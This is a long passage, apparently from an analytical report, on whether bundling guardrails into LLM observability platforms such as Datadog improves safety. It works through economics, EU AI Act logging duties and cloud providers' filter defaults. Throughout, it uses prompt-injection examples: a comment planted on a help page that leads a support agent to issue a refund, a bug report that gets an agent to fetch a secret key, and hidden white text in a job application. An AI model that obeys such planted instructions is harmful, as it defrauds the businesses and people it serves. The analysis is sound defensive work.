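Two of the theory's assumptions don't fit guardrails well. The vendor has to pay for computing time each time a guardrail checks a request, and some buyers may value the guardrail below zero because it delays replies and blocks real customers. Bakos and Brynjolfsson note that bundling works less well in both situations, unless buyers can freely ignore what they don't want. An off switch lets them do that, which makes a guardrail harmless to include, but the vendor then collects its 220 whether or not team A ever turns the guardrail on.

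The vendor in these models also faces no competition. In *Not Ready for Prime Time?*, Kobayashi (2005) surveyed the literature on bundling and found mostly theoretical papers with restrictive assumptions about monopoly. Team A could run a free platform on its own server instead of paying 110, so a real vendor would have to charge less. A would then save money, but it would still own a feature that it values at 10 and may never use.

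### What it takes to switch it on

Whether A uses its guardrail depends partly on how much work it takes to set up. A will leave it off if setup takes engineers' time worth 12, but should turn it on if that time is worth 2. Supporters of bundling say that a platform brings the figure down to about 2.

Datadog's instructions are good evidence for this view. Under Datadog's *Automatic Integrations*, a developer sets five environment variables (settings that a program reads when it starts) and loads Datadog's tracing library. One variable turns AI Guard on, two are access keys, and two identify the application and where it runs. The library then sends calls made through common packages, such as OpenAI's and Anthropic's, for checking. A team that already traces its application with Datadog has done much of this work. Teams whose agents run in Java, however, have to add each check to their code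 by hand.

Suppose an engineer's time costs $800 a day, and a separate product takes ten days for a security review, a contract and the integration, while a bundled one takes half a day. The separate product would cost $8,000 in engineering time and the bundled one $400, before any vendor charges. A team that expects a guardrail to save it $3,000 a year would turn on the bundled one but would find the separate one hard to justify.

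Delay used to be a serious drawback as well. In Matsuzaki's demonstration, each check took around two seconds. Datadog's current documentation, *AI Guard*, gives a typical time under 100 milliseconds, because a fast classifier clears most conversations and only suspicious ones go on to a large language model. Six checks would then add at most about 0.6 seconds to an ordinary request at the shop. Lin similarly argues that Galileo's small evaluation models let customers check live traffic continuously without paying for a frontier model as the judge.

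Busy applications need more than a few settings. The shop's 1 million requests a day average 694 a minute, so running six checks on each request means about 4,200 checks a minute. Datadog limits a customer's whole organisation to 700 a minute unless the customer asks for more.

A's valuation of 10 may also be wrong. Bakos and Brynjolfsson argue that bundles are a good way to introduce "experience goods", whose worth a buyer learns only by trying them. Guardrails are such a good. A team that has never checked its own traffic for planted instructions has little idea how many there are, and a month of running guardrails in monitor-only mode could raise or lower its valuation.

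### The data that a platform already holds

A guardrail that sees one message at a time can miss an attack obvious in context, such as the shop's refund. Tim Knudsen, who heads Datadog's security products, says in APMdigest's *Datadog Launches 100+ Capabilities* that AI Guard can use an agent's earlier steps to catch attacks that separate checks of prompts and replies miss. Forrester's *From Watchdog To Working Dog* (2026), an account of Datadog's conference by outside analysts, also treats the data Datadog already collects as its hoped-for edge over Check Point and Palo Alto Networks.

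The platform's main advantage is that its guardrail is already connected. Datadog's AI Guard gets the conversation at the moment of the call, from Datadog's library inside the application or from a gateway, so it doesn't have to search old traces. The advantage of being connected already is easy to overstate, because a rival's guardrail could check the same conversation equally well if a developer connected it at the same points.

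Many companies have not yet connected their agents to an observability platform. Elastic, another observability vendor, reports that 85% of respondents planned to enable LLM observability, but only 8% had finished. Another 36% were working on it, and 41% had not started. The survey, Dimensional Research's *The Landscape of Observability in 2026* (2025), covered more than 500 people responsible for observability at companies with over 500 employees. The 8% has probably grown since, but a company that hasn't connected its agents to a platform saves little work by choosing that platform's guardrail.

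### Alerts that come with a trace

An engineer who receives only the alert "prompt injection detected" still has a lot of work to do to find the source. Datadog links each AI Guard result to the trace of the same request, so the shop's engineer could follow the alert to the refund call, then to the help page, and delete the planted comment. In *What we learned about AI agent security by monitoring our agents*, Levine, Lejeail and Mooney describe this problem at Datadog itself, where ordinary logs could show an agent's last action without the prompt or document that led to it.

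They also built an alert that fires when one session contains both a suspected attempt to steal data and a tool result with sensitive data in it. The combination gave staff a better lead than either event alone, though it didn't prove that any data had left the company.

Better leads should make staff more willing to investigate. Forrester reports that developers begin to doubt security testing when they sort through long lists of findings, few of which matter, and that data from live systems can shorten those lists. Forrester was describing tools that scan ordinary code for weaknesses, so its report supports the argument only by analogy.

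Different people may also read the alert and the trace. Datadog's documentation describes its tracing product as a tool for developers and researchers, and AI Guard as one for security teams. Linking the alert to the trace helps only if the security analyst who sees the alert can understand the trace or knows which developer to call.

### Systems that nobody registered

A company can't protect an agent that it doesn't know it has. *AI Trust OS* (Bandara, Gunaratna and colleagues, 2026) proposes a program that reads traces in LangSmith and Datadog to find AI systems missing from the company's official list, then adds them. The research team includes employees of the consulting firms Deloitte and Accenture.

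Their test, on a single workspace, is weak evidence for the idea. It found an undeclared model in live use, but did so by querying Amazon's cloud service for a list of models, without using traces. The scan of 2,847 LangSmith traces instead found unredacted personal data: 43 email addresses, 19 phone numbers, 112 full names and 7 apparent Australian tax numbers.

Levine and colleagues give a better example, in which Datadog's discovery tool found agents and other applications inside the company that bypassed the approved gateway and sent requests straight to providers such as OpenAI. A list drawn from the gateway's records would have missed them all. Datadog had an advantage over specialist platforms because it already monitored servers and ordinary software. LangSmith can find an application that a developer traced but forgot to register, though it is much less likely to find one that nobody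 connected to it.

### A default that needs no enthusiasm

Team A still has to decide to turn its guardrail on. The strongest reply from bundling's defenders is that the guardrail should be on by default. Team A would then use it even without caring about prompt injection, as long as it had no strong reason to turn it off. Email services, for instance, filter spam for millions of people who have never opened the settings.

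In the case where setup would cost A 12, A leaves the guardrail off if that is the default, because 12 is more than the 10 it would gain. If the guardrail is on by default, A gets the 10 without doing anything. A's customers may gain more than A does, since they suffer when their card numbers leak, and A's valuation leaves out most of that harm.

Defaults can also keep a bad guardrail running. If wrong blocks made the guardrail worth −3 to A, and turning it off took effort worth 5, A would leave it on. So the reply works only for a guardrail that rarely interferes with real customers. The reply also fits a product that a vendor could ship better than it fits Datadog's current one, because AI Guard checks nothing until a developer enables it and then, by default, only monitors.

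A vendor could test the reply by randomly assigning similar customers to receive the same guardrail in one of three ways. Suppose 1,000 teams get it switched on, 1,000 get it switched off, and 1,000 are offered it as a separate purchase. If after six months 400 teams in the first group use it to block attacks, compared with 90 in the second and 60 in the third, defaults matter a great deal and bundling alone matters little. If 300 teams in the second group use it to block attacks, including the feature is enough to get many teams to start using it.

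The vendor would also have to ask whether each team already had a guardrail from another company, because switching products doesn't increase the number of protected teams. To test the claim about traces, it could remove the trace link from a random half of alerts and compare how many alerts in each half lead to a fix.

Datadog already has some of the data. Customers use policies in Datadog to set AI Guard to monitor or block, so the company could count how many do each. Bordeau and colleagues advise teams to start with monitoring and turn on blocking once they trust their policies, but give no figure for how many have.

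## The view that bundling reduces safety to a compliance item

People who doubt that bundling helps safety expect many customers to have a guardrail, never let it block anything, and still tell auditors that their AI application has guardrails. They reason that buyers can't tell a good guardrail from a poor one, so vendors compete on having one at all. Buyers' guides also reward vendors for having one, and laws often require records of what a system did without requiring anything to stop it. Vendors therefore build the checks that are easiest to build, and teams that own them put off harder work, such as limiting what their agents may do.

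Much of this reasoning comes from economists and security engineers writing about older products, and some parts of it fit LLM guardrails better than others.

### Why buyers can't see quality

Akerlof's *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970) explained how bad products can take over a market when sellers know the quality of what they sell and buyers don't. In 2001, the security engineer Ross Anderson's *Why Information Security is Hard* used the idea to explain why bad security products tend to drive out good ones. In Anderson's example, 100 good used cars are worth $3,000 each and 100 bad ones are worth $1,000 each. Buyers can't tell them apart, so they offer the average, $2,000. The owners of good cars won't sell at that price. Buyers soon notice that only bad cars are on offer, and the price falls to $1,000.

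Akerlof also showed that trade can stop altogether. Suppose the quality *x* of used cars is spread evenly between 0 and 2, an owner values a car at *x*, and a buyer values the same car at 1.5*x*. Every car is worth more to a buyer than to its owner, so all of them should be sold. But at any price *p* up to 2, only owners who value their cars at less than *p* will sell. The average quality of those cars is *p*/2, which is worth 0.75*p* to a buyer, so no buyer will pay *p*.

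Guardrails could follow the same pattern. Suppose the shop faces ten attacks a month like the planted comment and expects to lose $2,400 a month to them. A guardrail that stops 90% of them is worth $2,160 a month, and one that stops 20% is worth $480. If the market is split evenly between the two kinds and they look alike in a demonstration, the shop should pay at most the average, $1,320. A vendor that has to spend $1,500 a month per customer to keep the better guardrail up to date will lose money at that price, so it has a reason to offer the weaker one.

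Bundling can make this worse because the guardrail is no longer priced separately. A team that chooses a platform for its tracing has little reason to test the guardrail, so a vendor could raise the guardrail's detection rate from 20% to 90% without gaining customers.

Some evidence suggests that companies judge their own protection poorly. Financial Cryptography's *Ruminations on the State of the Security Nation* (2010) quotes research that Microsoft and the security company RSA commissioned from Forrester. Nearly every company rated its security controls as equally effective, although the number and cost of incidents varied widely. Some companies may have faced more attacks, and the research is 16 years old. Still, a rating that is the same for nearly everyone is little help in choosing a product. In a survey of security economics, Anderson and Moore also single out measurement as a problem,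 since companies can't manage risks better until they can measure them better.

Akerlof described several ways markets cope with hidden quality, including guarantees, brand names and licences. A brand might work fairly well here, because Datadog sells many products under one name and could lose sales of the others if a guardrail failed in public. Anderson was less hopeful about brands. He wrote that managers often buy products they know to be poor from well-known suppliers because this protects their jobs if something goes wrong, and that company lawyers praise it as due diligence. Guarantees would be more convincing, but a vendor doesn't normally refund the shop's $240.

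Independent tests could also help, depending on who pays for them. Anderson compares two government schemes for testing secure computer products. Under the American Orange Book, the government tested products it was itself going to rely on. Under the later Common Criteria, the vendor pays a commercial laboratory, so the vendor can look for the laboratory that asks the fewest questions. Anderson had been involved in about half a dozen disputes over such evaluations and found the scheme unsatisfactory in all of them. If vendors paid for a guardrail benchmark, they would have the same incentive to look for a lenient tester.

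Grigg (2008), in *The Market for Silver Bullets*, rejects the comparison with used cars because sellers of security, like buyers, often don't know how good the products are. The owner of a burglar alarm can check that it beeps, but can't easily tell whether it prevents burglaries. Hiring a burglar to test it is impractical, and the next burglar may use a different method.

Grigg puts the buyer's problem in a formula. If an attack costs *C* and happens with probability *p*, the expected loss is *Cp*. A product that cuts the cost by a share *S* and the probability by a share *s* leaves a loss of *C*(1 − *S*) × *p*(1 − *s*). Its benefit is the difference:

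*Cp*(*S* + *s* − *sS*)

A simple guardrail blocks some attacks but doesn't reduce the cost of the rest, so *S* is zero and the benefit is *Cps*. The shop can estimate *C* from its refunds, but if neither the shop nor the vendor knows *s*, neither can say what the guardrail is worth.

Guardrails are easier to test than burglar alarms. A developer can run thousands of recorded attacks through a guardrail overnight and measure *s* for them. The value will probably be lower for new attacks written by someone who has studied the guardrail. Akerlof's model therefore seems a reasonable fit for known attacks, where a vendor with many customers should know more than any one of them, while Grigg's objection is stronger for new attacks.

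### What buyers' guides compare

Openlayer's *10 best LLM observability tools to know in February 2026* (2026) illustrates how vendors advertise safety features. Openlayer sells one of the ten platforms and ranks it first. The guide opens with a scenario in which a colleague asks the reader whether the company's models comply with the EU AI Act, but the reader's dashboard shows only delays and error rates.

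The guide's comparison table has eight rows, including real-time guardrails, prompt injection prevention, blocking of personal data leaks and automated compliance mapping, which matches a company's controls to the requirements of a law. Most cells contain yes or no. Openlayer's own column has seven yeses and "100+ tests". No row gives the share of attacks a product stops or how often it blocks real customers by mistake, so a guardrail that stops 90% of attacks and one that stops 20% would both get a yes.

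Even the table's yes-or-no entries can be unreliable. The guide's text says that Galileo has no prebuilt test library, but the table says it has one. The text describes Arize's guardrails as limited, but the table marks them as a no. LangSmith also gets a no for its test library, but Imoh's *Top 10 Best LLM Observability Tools in 2026* credits it with more than 30 built-in evaluation metrics, some for safety. Openlayer and Imoh may be counting different things, or LangSmith may have added metrics between the two guides.

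Imoh's guide, written for developers, also counts against the idea that checklists push vendors into adding safety features for show. Its summary table compares each product's type, licence, best use and starting price, but has no column for safety. A developer could use it to choose between Langfuse at $29 a month and Braintrust at $249 without considering guardrails, which appear only in the row for Galileo. *The 10 Coolest AI Observability And Governance Tools Of 2026 (So Far)* (Whiting, 2026), written for companies that resell software, lists what Arize checks for, including hallucinations, toxicity and changes in data, but gives no figures for what share of these problems it detects.

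Three guides are too few to show how most companies buy, and one of them is an advertisement. A list of features is a sensible first filter because it rules out products without guardrails. A bank can then test the remaining two or three products on its own traffic. A small team is more likely to choose from the list alone, which doesn't show how well each product detects problems.

### Records that the law requires

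The EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, suits this kind of marketing because it requires logging, which observability platforms already do. *Article 12 and the Logging Mandate* (2026), a blog post by the security vendor FireTail, predicts that most organisations will first feel the Act through its logging article, and says that manual exports and a reviewer's notes won't satisfy that article.

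The logging duties apply only to high-risk systems. These include AI used for purposes listed in the Act's Annex III, such as screening job applicants, and AI that serves as a safety component in products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices. The shop's support agent probably falls outside both groups.

artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12* gives the text of the main duty, under which a high-risk system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The records have to help people identify risks and major changes, follow the system after its release and monitor its operation. This duty falls on the provider, the company that develops the system and sells it or puts it into use under its own name. Providers must also keep the logs they control for at least six months, under the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*. European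 Commission's *Article 26* has the same minimum for deployers, the organisations that use the system in their work. A company that builds a hiring tool for its own use is both provider and deployer. The observability vendor is usually neither, so it is selling help with somebody else's duty.

These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amendment passed in July, moved the start to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems. Systems already in use by then remain exempt until their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. Openlayer and FireTail published their pages before the amendment, so a customer who hurried to buy a platform for the original deadline did so more than a year before the duties would apply.

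A system can meet the logging duty without blocking anything. Suppose a company's hiring agent reads applications and chooses whom to interview. One applicant hides an instruction in white text to rank their application first, and the model follows it. The system records the application, the ranking and the time, and the company keeps the record for six months. The applicant still gets the interview, possibly in place of a better candidate.

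The company could still be breaking other parts of the Act. The amendment's explanation lists attacks by third parties among the risks that the high-risk requirements address. Article 26 also requires deployers to do much more than keep logs.

| Duty | Who has it | Can software that blocks nothing meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Be able to record events automatically | Provider | Yes |
| Keep logs for at least six months | Provider and deployer | Yes |
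| Assign trained people with authority to oversee the system | Deployer | Yes, but the company needs the people |
| Monitor the system, suspend it if it presents a risk, and report serious incidents | Deployer | Yes, but staff have to act |

Since 2 December 2026, an amendment to the Act has banned AI systems that generate sexual images of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. If a system isn't intended to do this but foreseeably could, its provider needs reasonable safeguards that reliably prevent it. The amendment lists prompt guardrails, content filters and training the model to refuse as possible safeguards. A log of the images would not be enough, so the claim that European law requires only records is too strong.

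A company can still show an auditor its records much more easily than it can show that its defences are good. The European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) reports that only one of the European standards for high-risk systems, the one on quality management, had been published. Companies that follow such standards are legally presumed to comply. Until the others appear, a company can prove that it has logs but has no agreed measure of whether its protection against attacks is good enough.

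The Act also gives no specific guidance on which data to log and leaves this to the provider's assessment of the risks, according to appliedAI Institute's *Record-keeping*. The main exception is remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, for which Article 12 lists minimum contents. A vendor's list can be much longer. Prediction Guard's *EU AI Act compliance audit log* includes the model version, the operator's identity, the decision logic and any risk flags. A customer who follows that list may pay for more logging than the law requires, but will also have more information for investigating an attack.

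Anderson's work on cash machines suggests that the law could do more for security by changing who pays for failures. When a customer disputed a withdrawal, American banks had to prove the customer wrong, while in Britain, Norway and the Netherlands the burden of proof was on the customer. Customers there found it almost impossible to prove their case, and the banks grew careless. American banks suffered much less fraud while spending less on security. If operators had to repay the people their agents harmed, they would have a similar reason to find out whether their guardrails work.

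### Card numbers and sequences of actions

A few lines of code can detect a card number. It has a known length, and its last digit is calculated from the others, so about nine in ten random strings of digits of that length fail the check. Toxic language is harder to detect, but what counts as a threat is the same in almost any application, so a vendor can train one classifier and sell it to every customer.

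Harmful sequences of actions are much harder to detect than card numbers. Suppose the shop's agent looks up an order, changes the email address on the account, sends a password reset to the new address and then issues a refund. Each step is ordinary, but together they may mean that somebody is stealing the account, or that a real customer has lost access to an old email address. An agent with 20 tools can make 160,000 different sequences of four calls, and which of them are harmful depends on the shop's own rules. A vendor would have to learn those rules for each customer, so it has good commercial reasons to start with card numbers.

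Openlayer's table fits this pattern, with rows for prompt injection and leaks of personal data but none for harmful sequences of tool calls. But Openlayer's text advertises guardrails across agent workflows, and a missing row shows what a vendor thinks will sell, which may differ from what its product can detect. Some vendors, including Datadog, already check more than single messages.

Simple checks are also useful. A basic detector can catch many leaks like the unredacted names and email addresses that Bandara and colleagues found in LangSmith traces. The danger is that a team with a good filter for card numbers will believe its refund tool is safe too.

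### Whether owning a guardrail displaces other work

That belief could lead a team to skip something more useful. The shop could set the $20 refund limit, with staff approval for anything larger. If a manager cancels that project because the shop now owns a guardrail, the purchase could leave the shop worse off. Grigg's formula gives the size of the effect. With ten attacks a month, and ignoring the staff time spent on approvals, the shop's losses would be:

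| What the shop has | Monthly loss | Saving |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | $2,400 | – |
| A guardrail that stops 60% of attacks | $960 | $1,440 |
| A $20 limit on refunds | $200 | $2,200 |
| Both | $80 | $2,320 |

A shop that swaps the limit for the guardrail loses $760 more each month, while one that would never have set a limit saves $1,440. Even if the guardrail always displaced the limit, total losses across many such shops would fall as long as fewer than about 65% of them would otherwise have set a limit. If the guardrail stops only 20% of attacks, that threshold drops to about 22%. Displacement therefore matters much more when the guardrail is poor, which is also when the buyer is least likely to know its real value.

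Grigg and Anderson offer only indirect evidence for displacement. Grigg argues that buyers who can't judge security products herd toward whatever counts as best practice, more to reduce outside costs than to gain security. Grigg also cites the security writer Simson Garfinkel's complaint that companies concentrate on tools when better controls and processes would bring greater benefits, and adds that changing tools is easier than changing habits. This is plausible, but it doesn't show that buying a tool caused any company to drop a better control, since some companies would have adopted neither.

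A bundled guardrail could also encourage further safety measures. In monitor-only mode, it might report three planted comments in its first week, and the manager might approve the refund limit as a result. Researchers could test for displacement directly by following similar teams with and without a bundled guardrail and counting how many later restricted their agents' permissions. If 30% of teams without one did so, compared with 15% of teams with one, the displacement effect would be large.

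### What a compliance purchase can still do

A platform that a company buys for its auditors can still be useful to its engineers. Engineers often struggle to get money for a guardrail because nobody can say how many attacks it will stop, but a legal deadline gives the company a reason to pay without that estimate. Once the application sends its traces to the platform, turning on a bundled guardrail takes little extra work. The engineers may also use the traces every day to fix ordinary faults, which keeps the records in better condition than if only auditors opened them.

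Records also make it possible to investigate incidents. Suppose the comment on the shop's help page went unnoticed for six months and caused ten refunds a month. If the shop keeps traces for 30 days, it can find about ten of those refunds, worth $2,400. If it kept traces for six months, as the Act requires for high-risk systems, it could find all 60, worth $14,400, and see when they started. A deployer that must report serious incidents under Article 26 would struggle to describe one without such records.

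Unless the shop opted in to recording message content, it would not have the retrieved text, so it would know that 60 refunds happened but not which page caused them.

Compliance work can also force a company to decide who is responsible for stopping an agent. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, warns that "an organizational chart is not an oversight control". It says companies should name the reviewer and specify what that person may decide, what triggers an intervention and where to escalate a problem. At the shop, this would mean choosing someone who can switch off the refund tool on a Saturday night and giving that person an account on the platform.

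## The view that enforcement belongs in a separate layer

A third group accepts that observability platforms are good at showing developers what happened, but doubts that they are the right place to prevent it. A developer who runs a guardrail inside an application can loosen or remove it, and may want to, to keep the application fast and its customers happy. On this view, someone outside the application team should be responsible for the control, and the team shouldn't be able to change it easily. Some supporters would give this responsibility to a company's security team, and others to model and cloud providers, whose filters can protect customers who never buy a safety product.

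### Enforcement by the security team

Security teams already block attacks on websites without changing the sites' code. Cloudflare, which carries and protects web traffic, applies the same approach to language models. In *Block unsafe prompts targeting your LLM endpoints with Firewall for AI*, Radwan and Deschamps describe a firewall that checks prompts before they reach an application, whichever model the application uses. The security team writes the firewall's rules in the same system as its other web rules. Microsoft offers a similar check in its Entra AI Gateway, according to Microsoft Tech Community.

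Moving the control to another team changes which mistakes its owner notices. Suppose a guardrail at the shop wrongly blocks 50 customers a week, at $4 of staff time each, and stops two $240 refunds. It costs $200 and saves $480, so the shop should keep it, but the product team hears the complaints and may switch it off. If wrong blocks rose to 200 a week, the guardrail would cost $800 and the shop should loosen it, but a security team that never hears the complaints would have little reason to do so.

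Left to themselves, developers seem to set few limits on coding agents, at least in public code. Madatha (2026), in *A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents*, examined 6,145 files that configure coding agents and found that fewer than 1% declared what the agent was allowed to do. In the same kind of project, 33% of the files that automate software builds declared permissions. The 1% figure is rough because it rests on 31 confirmed cases and a parser that Madatha calls fragile. Some teams may also set their limits elsewhere.

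Madatha proposes a control layer, separate from observability, that enforces permissions and lists of forbidden commands in ordinary code. The layer uses ordinary code because, in this view, one unpredictable component can't be trusted to control another. That rules out an LLM judge as a control but allows a fixed rule such as a $20 refund limit.

### Where a check sits

Matsuzaki's demonstration, in which a bug report tricked an agent into fetching a secret key, also compared two places to put a guardrail. In the first, Amazon Web Services (AWS) ran the agent, and the developer's code ran only inside each tool, where it received the current call's arguments but none of the conversation. Matsuzaki reports that a guardrail there detected the key in the tool's output and could have kept it out of the reply. But it could not assess whether fetching the key made sense, because it did not receive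 the user's request. In the second, the developer ran the agent, and Datadog's AI Guard checked each step against the whole conversation.

With blocking on, either guardrail would have prevented the leak. The difference between them matters more for the shop's refund tool. A key does no harm until it leaves the system, so checking the tool's output is soon enough, but a refund tool produces output only after the money has gone. A check on the refund's arguments could run earlier, but it would find only a valid order number and a plausible amount.

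Datadog sells the second arrangement, so it has an interest in this comparison, but AWS describes much the same gap in its own filters. AWS's *Extend Amazon Bedrock Guardrails to Tool Interactions Using the Strands Agents SDK* explains that filters around the model don't check the arguments an agent passes to a tool, or outside data as it enters the agent. It recommends extra checks on incoming messages and before and after each tool call, and includes sample code. Before a tool call, the sample sends each text argument to the guardrail separately and skips numbers, so the guardrail never receives the $240 if the shop stores the refund amount as a number. A developer could still add a $20 limit before the tool call.

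| Where the check sits | What it can read | What it can do about the refund |
|---|---|---|
| In front of the application | The customer's message | Nothing, because the question about the parcel is harmless |
| At a gateway between the application and the model | Text going to and from the model | Catch the planted comment, or the model's request for a refund |
| Inside the refund tool | The order number and the amount | Refuse anything over a limit |
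| Inside the application, at each step | The whole conversation | Notice that nobody asked for a refund |

More context can make a check easier to manipulate. A check that reads the whole conversation also reads the attacker's text, and if a language model does the checking, the attacker can use the planted comment to try to persuade it that the refund is routine. A limit inside the refund tool has almost no context, but no wording can make the tool pay more than the limit.

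An enforcement layer also misses any activity that doesn't pass through it, wherever it is placed. Datadog found that some of its own internal applications bypassed the approved gateway. Microsoft applies Foundry's agent guardrails only to agents built in its own agent service, even if the customer has registered other agents in the same control panel. At launch, Cloudflare's firewall checked prompts but not replies. It also stopped waiting for checks after two seconds and relied on those that had finished.

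### Who answers for the refund

Gupta (2026), in *Everyone Bought AI Observability. Nobody Owns Agent Behavior*, argues that companies have bought observability and security tools but still have a gap between them. Engineers buy a platform such as Langfuse, which shows how an agent reached a decision but can't stop it. The head of security buys a product that can block traffic, from a company such as Palo Alto Networks, but that product can't assess whether a decision was right. If the agent refunds the wrong order, each team can show that its tool worked.

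Gupta supports this with an OutSystems survey of 1,900 IT leaders, in which 96% had agents in live use but only 12% said they could govern them. Gupta blames a lack of ownership, but companies with a clear owner and poor tools could have given the same answers. The two kinds of tool are also less separate than Gupta suggests, since Datadog sells both.

The shop could still end up in the position Gupta describes. Engineering chose the platform and left its guardrail in monitor-only mode. Security has to explain the lost $240, but nobody on that team has a platform account. Neither team decides how large a refund may be, since that is up to customer service or finance. If security had its own gateway, it could block the planted comment, but it would still have to ask someone else whether a $240 refund is normal. Like the IAPP, Gupta advises companies to name an accountable person, and to do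 it before choosing a tool. That seems right whichever team runs the guardrail.

### Filters from model and cloud providers

If providers handle enforcement, their customers don't have to decide which team should buy it. Requests already pass through the provider's machines, so a filter there can reach a three-person startup as easily as a bank. The effect depends on which filters the provider turns on, and the three largest cloud companies have made very different choices.

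Microsoft blocks the most by default. On Azure, its cloud service, it blocks any prompt or reply for text models that reaches medium severity for hate, violence, sexual content or self-harm. It also checks prompts for jailbreaks, and replies for protected text and code. Customers can adjust the filters, but they need Microsoft's approval to turn the harm filters off.

According to Google's *Safety settings*, Google leaves its adjustable filters for harassment, hate speech, sexual content, dangerous content and jailbreaks off by default in Gemini 2.5 and later models, because it considers the models already safe enough for most uses. Gemini can therefore still refuse requests when the filters are off.

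Developers cannot turn off some of Google's protections. Google Cloud's *Safety and content filters* lists fixed filters for child sexual abuse material and sensitive personal data. Firebase's *Understand and configure safety settings*, Google's guide for app developers, also mentions built-in protection against cyberattacks and dangerous weapons. For the adjustable settings, Google Cloud gives the default as "off" in one place and "medium and above" in its instructions for direct web requests, so a developer should set the level explicitly.

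Amazon Bedrock, the AWS service that offers models from several companies, applies no guardrail until a customer creates one. According to AWS's *How Amazon Bedrock Guardrails works*, the application normally has to name the guardrail when it calls the model. AWS charges for each type of filter in a guardrail, so turning filters on for everyone would raise every customer's bill. Adversa AI's *Amazon Bedrock Agents Security Risks*, an assessment by a security company, gives Bedrock's agents a low score for defence because their guardrails are off by default.

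| Default for | Azure text models | Gemini 2.5 and later | Amazon Bedrock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful content | Blocks at medium severity and above | Adjustable filters off, a few fixed protections on | No guardrail |
| Jailbreaks in the user's message | Check on | Filter off | No guardrail |
| Instructions hidden in a document | Not among the defaults | Not among the adjustable filters | No guardrail |

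By default, none of these filters would have searched the shop's help page for a planted instruction. Microsoft offers a check for this in Azure but lists it as off by default.

Providers can also improve a filter for all their customers at once, though they don't all do so. AWS automatically updates the models behind its guardrails, which can add protection against new attacks but can also change what a filter blocks. Google Cloud doesn't update the adjustable filters of a model it has already released, so those filters behave more predictably but may miss new kinds of attack.

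### What a provider doesn't know

A provider's filter receives text with little information about where it came from or what it is for. When an application calls a model directly, Microsoft runs its harm filters on the latest user message. Microsoft can search a document for hidden instructions only if the developer has marked where the document begins and ends. For agents, it can run the same search on a tool's response, where the shop's help page would appear.

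AWS has a related difficulty, because a developer's instructions look much like an attacker's in that both tell the model how to behave. In *Detect prompt attacks with Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*, AWS therefore asks developers to tag the user's part of the prompt, so that the filter checks only that part. The planted comment came from a help page, so an engineer who tagged only the customer's question would leave the comment unchecked.

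Providers also don't know what is normal for each application. A death threat is alarming in the shop's chat but may be ordinary dialogue in a video game, and Google suggests that game developers may want looser settings. Customers can supply some of this information by writing their own rules. AWS's *Detect and filter harmful content by using Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* gives the example of a bank that blocks requests for illegal investment advice. But a provider's filter was supposed to save customers this work, and a filter with a list of forbidden topics still couldn't detect that a question about a late parcel shouldn't lead to a refund.

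### The case for joining the layers

Supporters of bundling can reply that a separate layer loses the context that makes a platform useful. Cloudflare's firewall, for example, logs its result for each prompt but not the prompt itself. This is good for privacy, but an analyst who wants to know why the firewall blocked a customer has to find the request in the engineers' platform. If the two systems don't share an identifier, the analyst might have to match timestamps by hand.

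Separate layers can also cost more and add delay. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails supports cross-account safeguards with centralized control and management* describes guardrails for an organisation, an account and an application, with a charge for each one AWS enforces. If all three contain the same filter, the strictest setting applies and the other two add nothing. At an invented price of $100 a day per filter, the shop would pay $300 a day for the protection that one $100 filter provides. Microsoft estimates a delay of 50 to 100 milliseconds each time a guardrail runs, so running guardrails at four points would add 0.2 to 0.4 seconds, and a second product that repeated the same checks in sequence could double that.

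A company may also never buy the separate product, or may install it without setting up any checks. According to NVIDIA's *Default Guardrail Configurations*, the company's NeMo Guardrails tool sends requests straight to the model with no safety check unless the developer specifies a different configuration.

Several sellers now own both the observability and enforcement layers, including Cisco and Palo Alto Networks through their acquisitions. AWS connected its own two layers in June. *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore now supports Bedrock Guardrails in policy* (2026) announced guardrails that run at a gateway, outside the agent's code, and record their results in AWS's observability product. A planted comment can't make the agent skip these checks, because the agent doesn't control them. Engineers can still look up what the checks found. The guardrails cover only tools, agents and models that the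 customer has connected through the gateway.

An observability company can also help without blocking attacks itself. Datadog's *Bedrock Agent Guardrails should have the Prompt Attack filter enabled* describes a rule that checks that a customer's Bedrock agents have AWS's filter set to block attacks at high sensitivity. A security team could use the rule to find agents whose developers never turned the filter on.

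### Who sets the policy

If one company can sell both layers, the dispute is more about who can change the settings than about which product to buy. AWS lets an administrator attach a guardrail to every account in an organisation, and the teams that use those accounts can't edit it. They can add their own guardrails, but the strictest rule applies.

Azure gives more control to whoever configures the application. An agent's guardrail completely replaces the one on its model, so a strict setting on the model doesn't carry over to an agent with a looser one. A developer can also choose a different guardrail for a single request by adding a line to it.

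Suppose one company runs both the shop and a game studio, and its security team sets a strict filter for violence everywhere. On AWS, the studio can't loosen the filter for its villains' dialogue until the security team changes the policy for the studio's account. On Azure, a studio developer with the right permissions could loosen it in minutes, but so could a developer at the shop, where the filter is useful.

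Central control also depends on careful setup. On AWS, an incorrect guardrail identifier can leave the safeguards unenforced and cut applications off from their models. Administrators must also decide whether developers' tags can limit which parts of a prompt the guardrail checks. AWS's *Apply cross-account safeguards with Amazon Bedrock Guardrails enforcements* (2026) advises setting the policy to "ignore" these tags so that teams can't bypass the guardrail, but the sample policy beside that advice uses "honor". A security team that copies the sample unchanged would let developers choose which text the guardrail checks.

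## What the platforms do by default

By default, an LLM observability platform usually records what an application does but doesn't protect it against attacks. Supporters of bundling think adding protection is a small enough step that most teams will take it, while critics expect most teams never will. The defaults show how much work each product leaves to developers, but not whether developers will do it.

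The table compares the OpenTelemetry standard, three platforms and three gateways (Helicone, Cloudflare's AI Gateway and the open-source LiteLLM). A dash means the vendor's description of its safety features doesn't cover the point.

| Product | Message text recorded | Personal data redacted | Attacks detected | Requests blocked | When a check is overloaded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenTelemetry | No | No text to redact | No | No | No check to overload |
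| Langfuse | Yes, with its OpenAI integration | No, needs an outside library | No | No | No check to overload |
| Datadog | Yes | Once somebody opens a settings page | No, until a developer enables AI Guard | No, AI Guard starts in monitor-only mode | Integrations let calls through |
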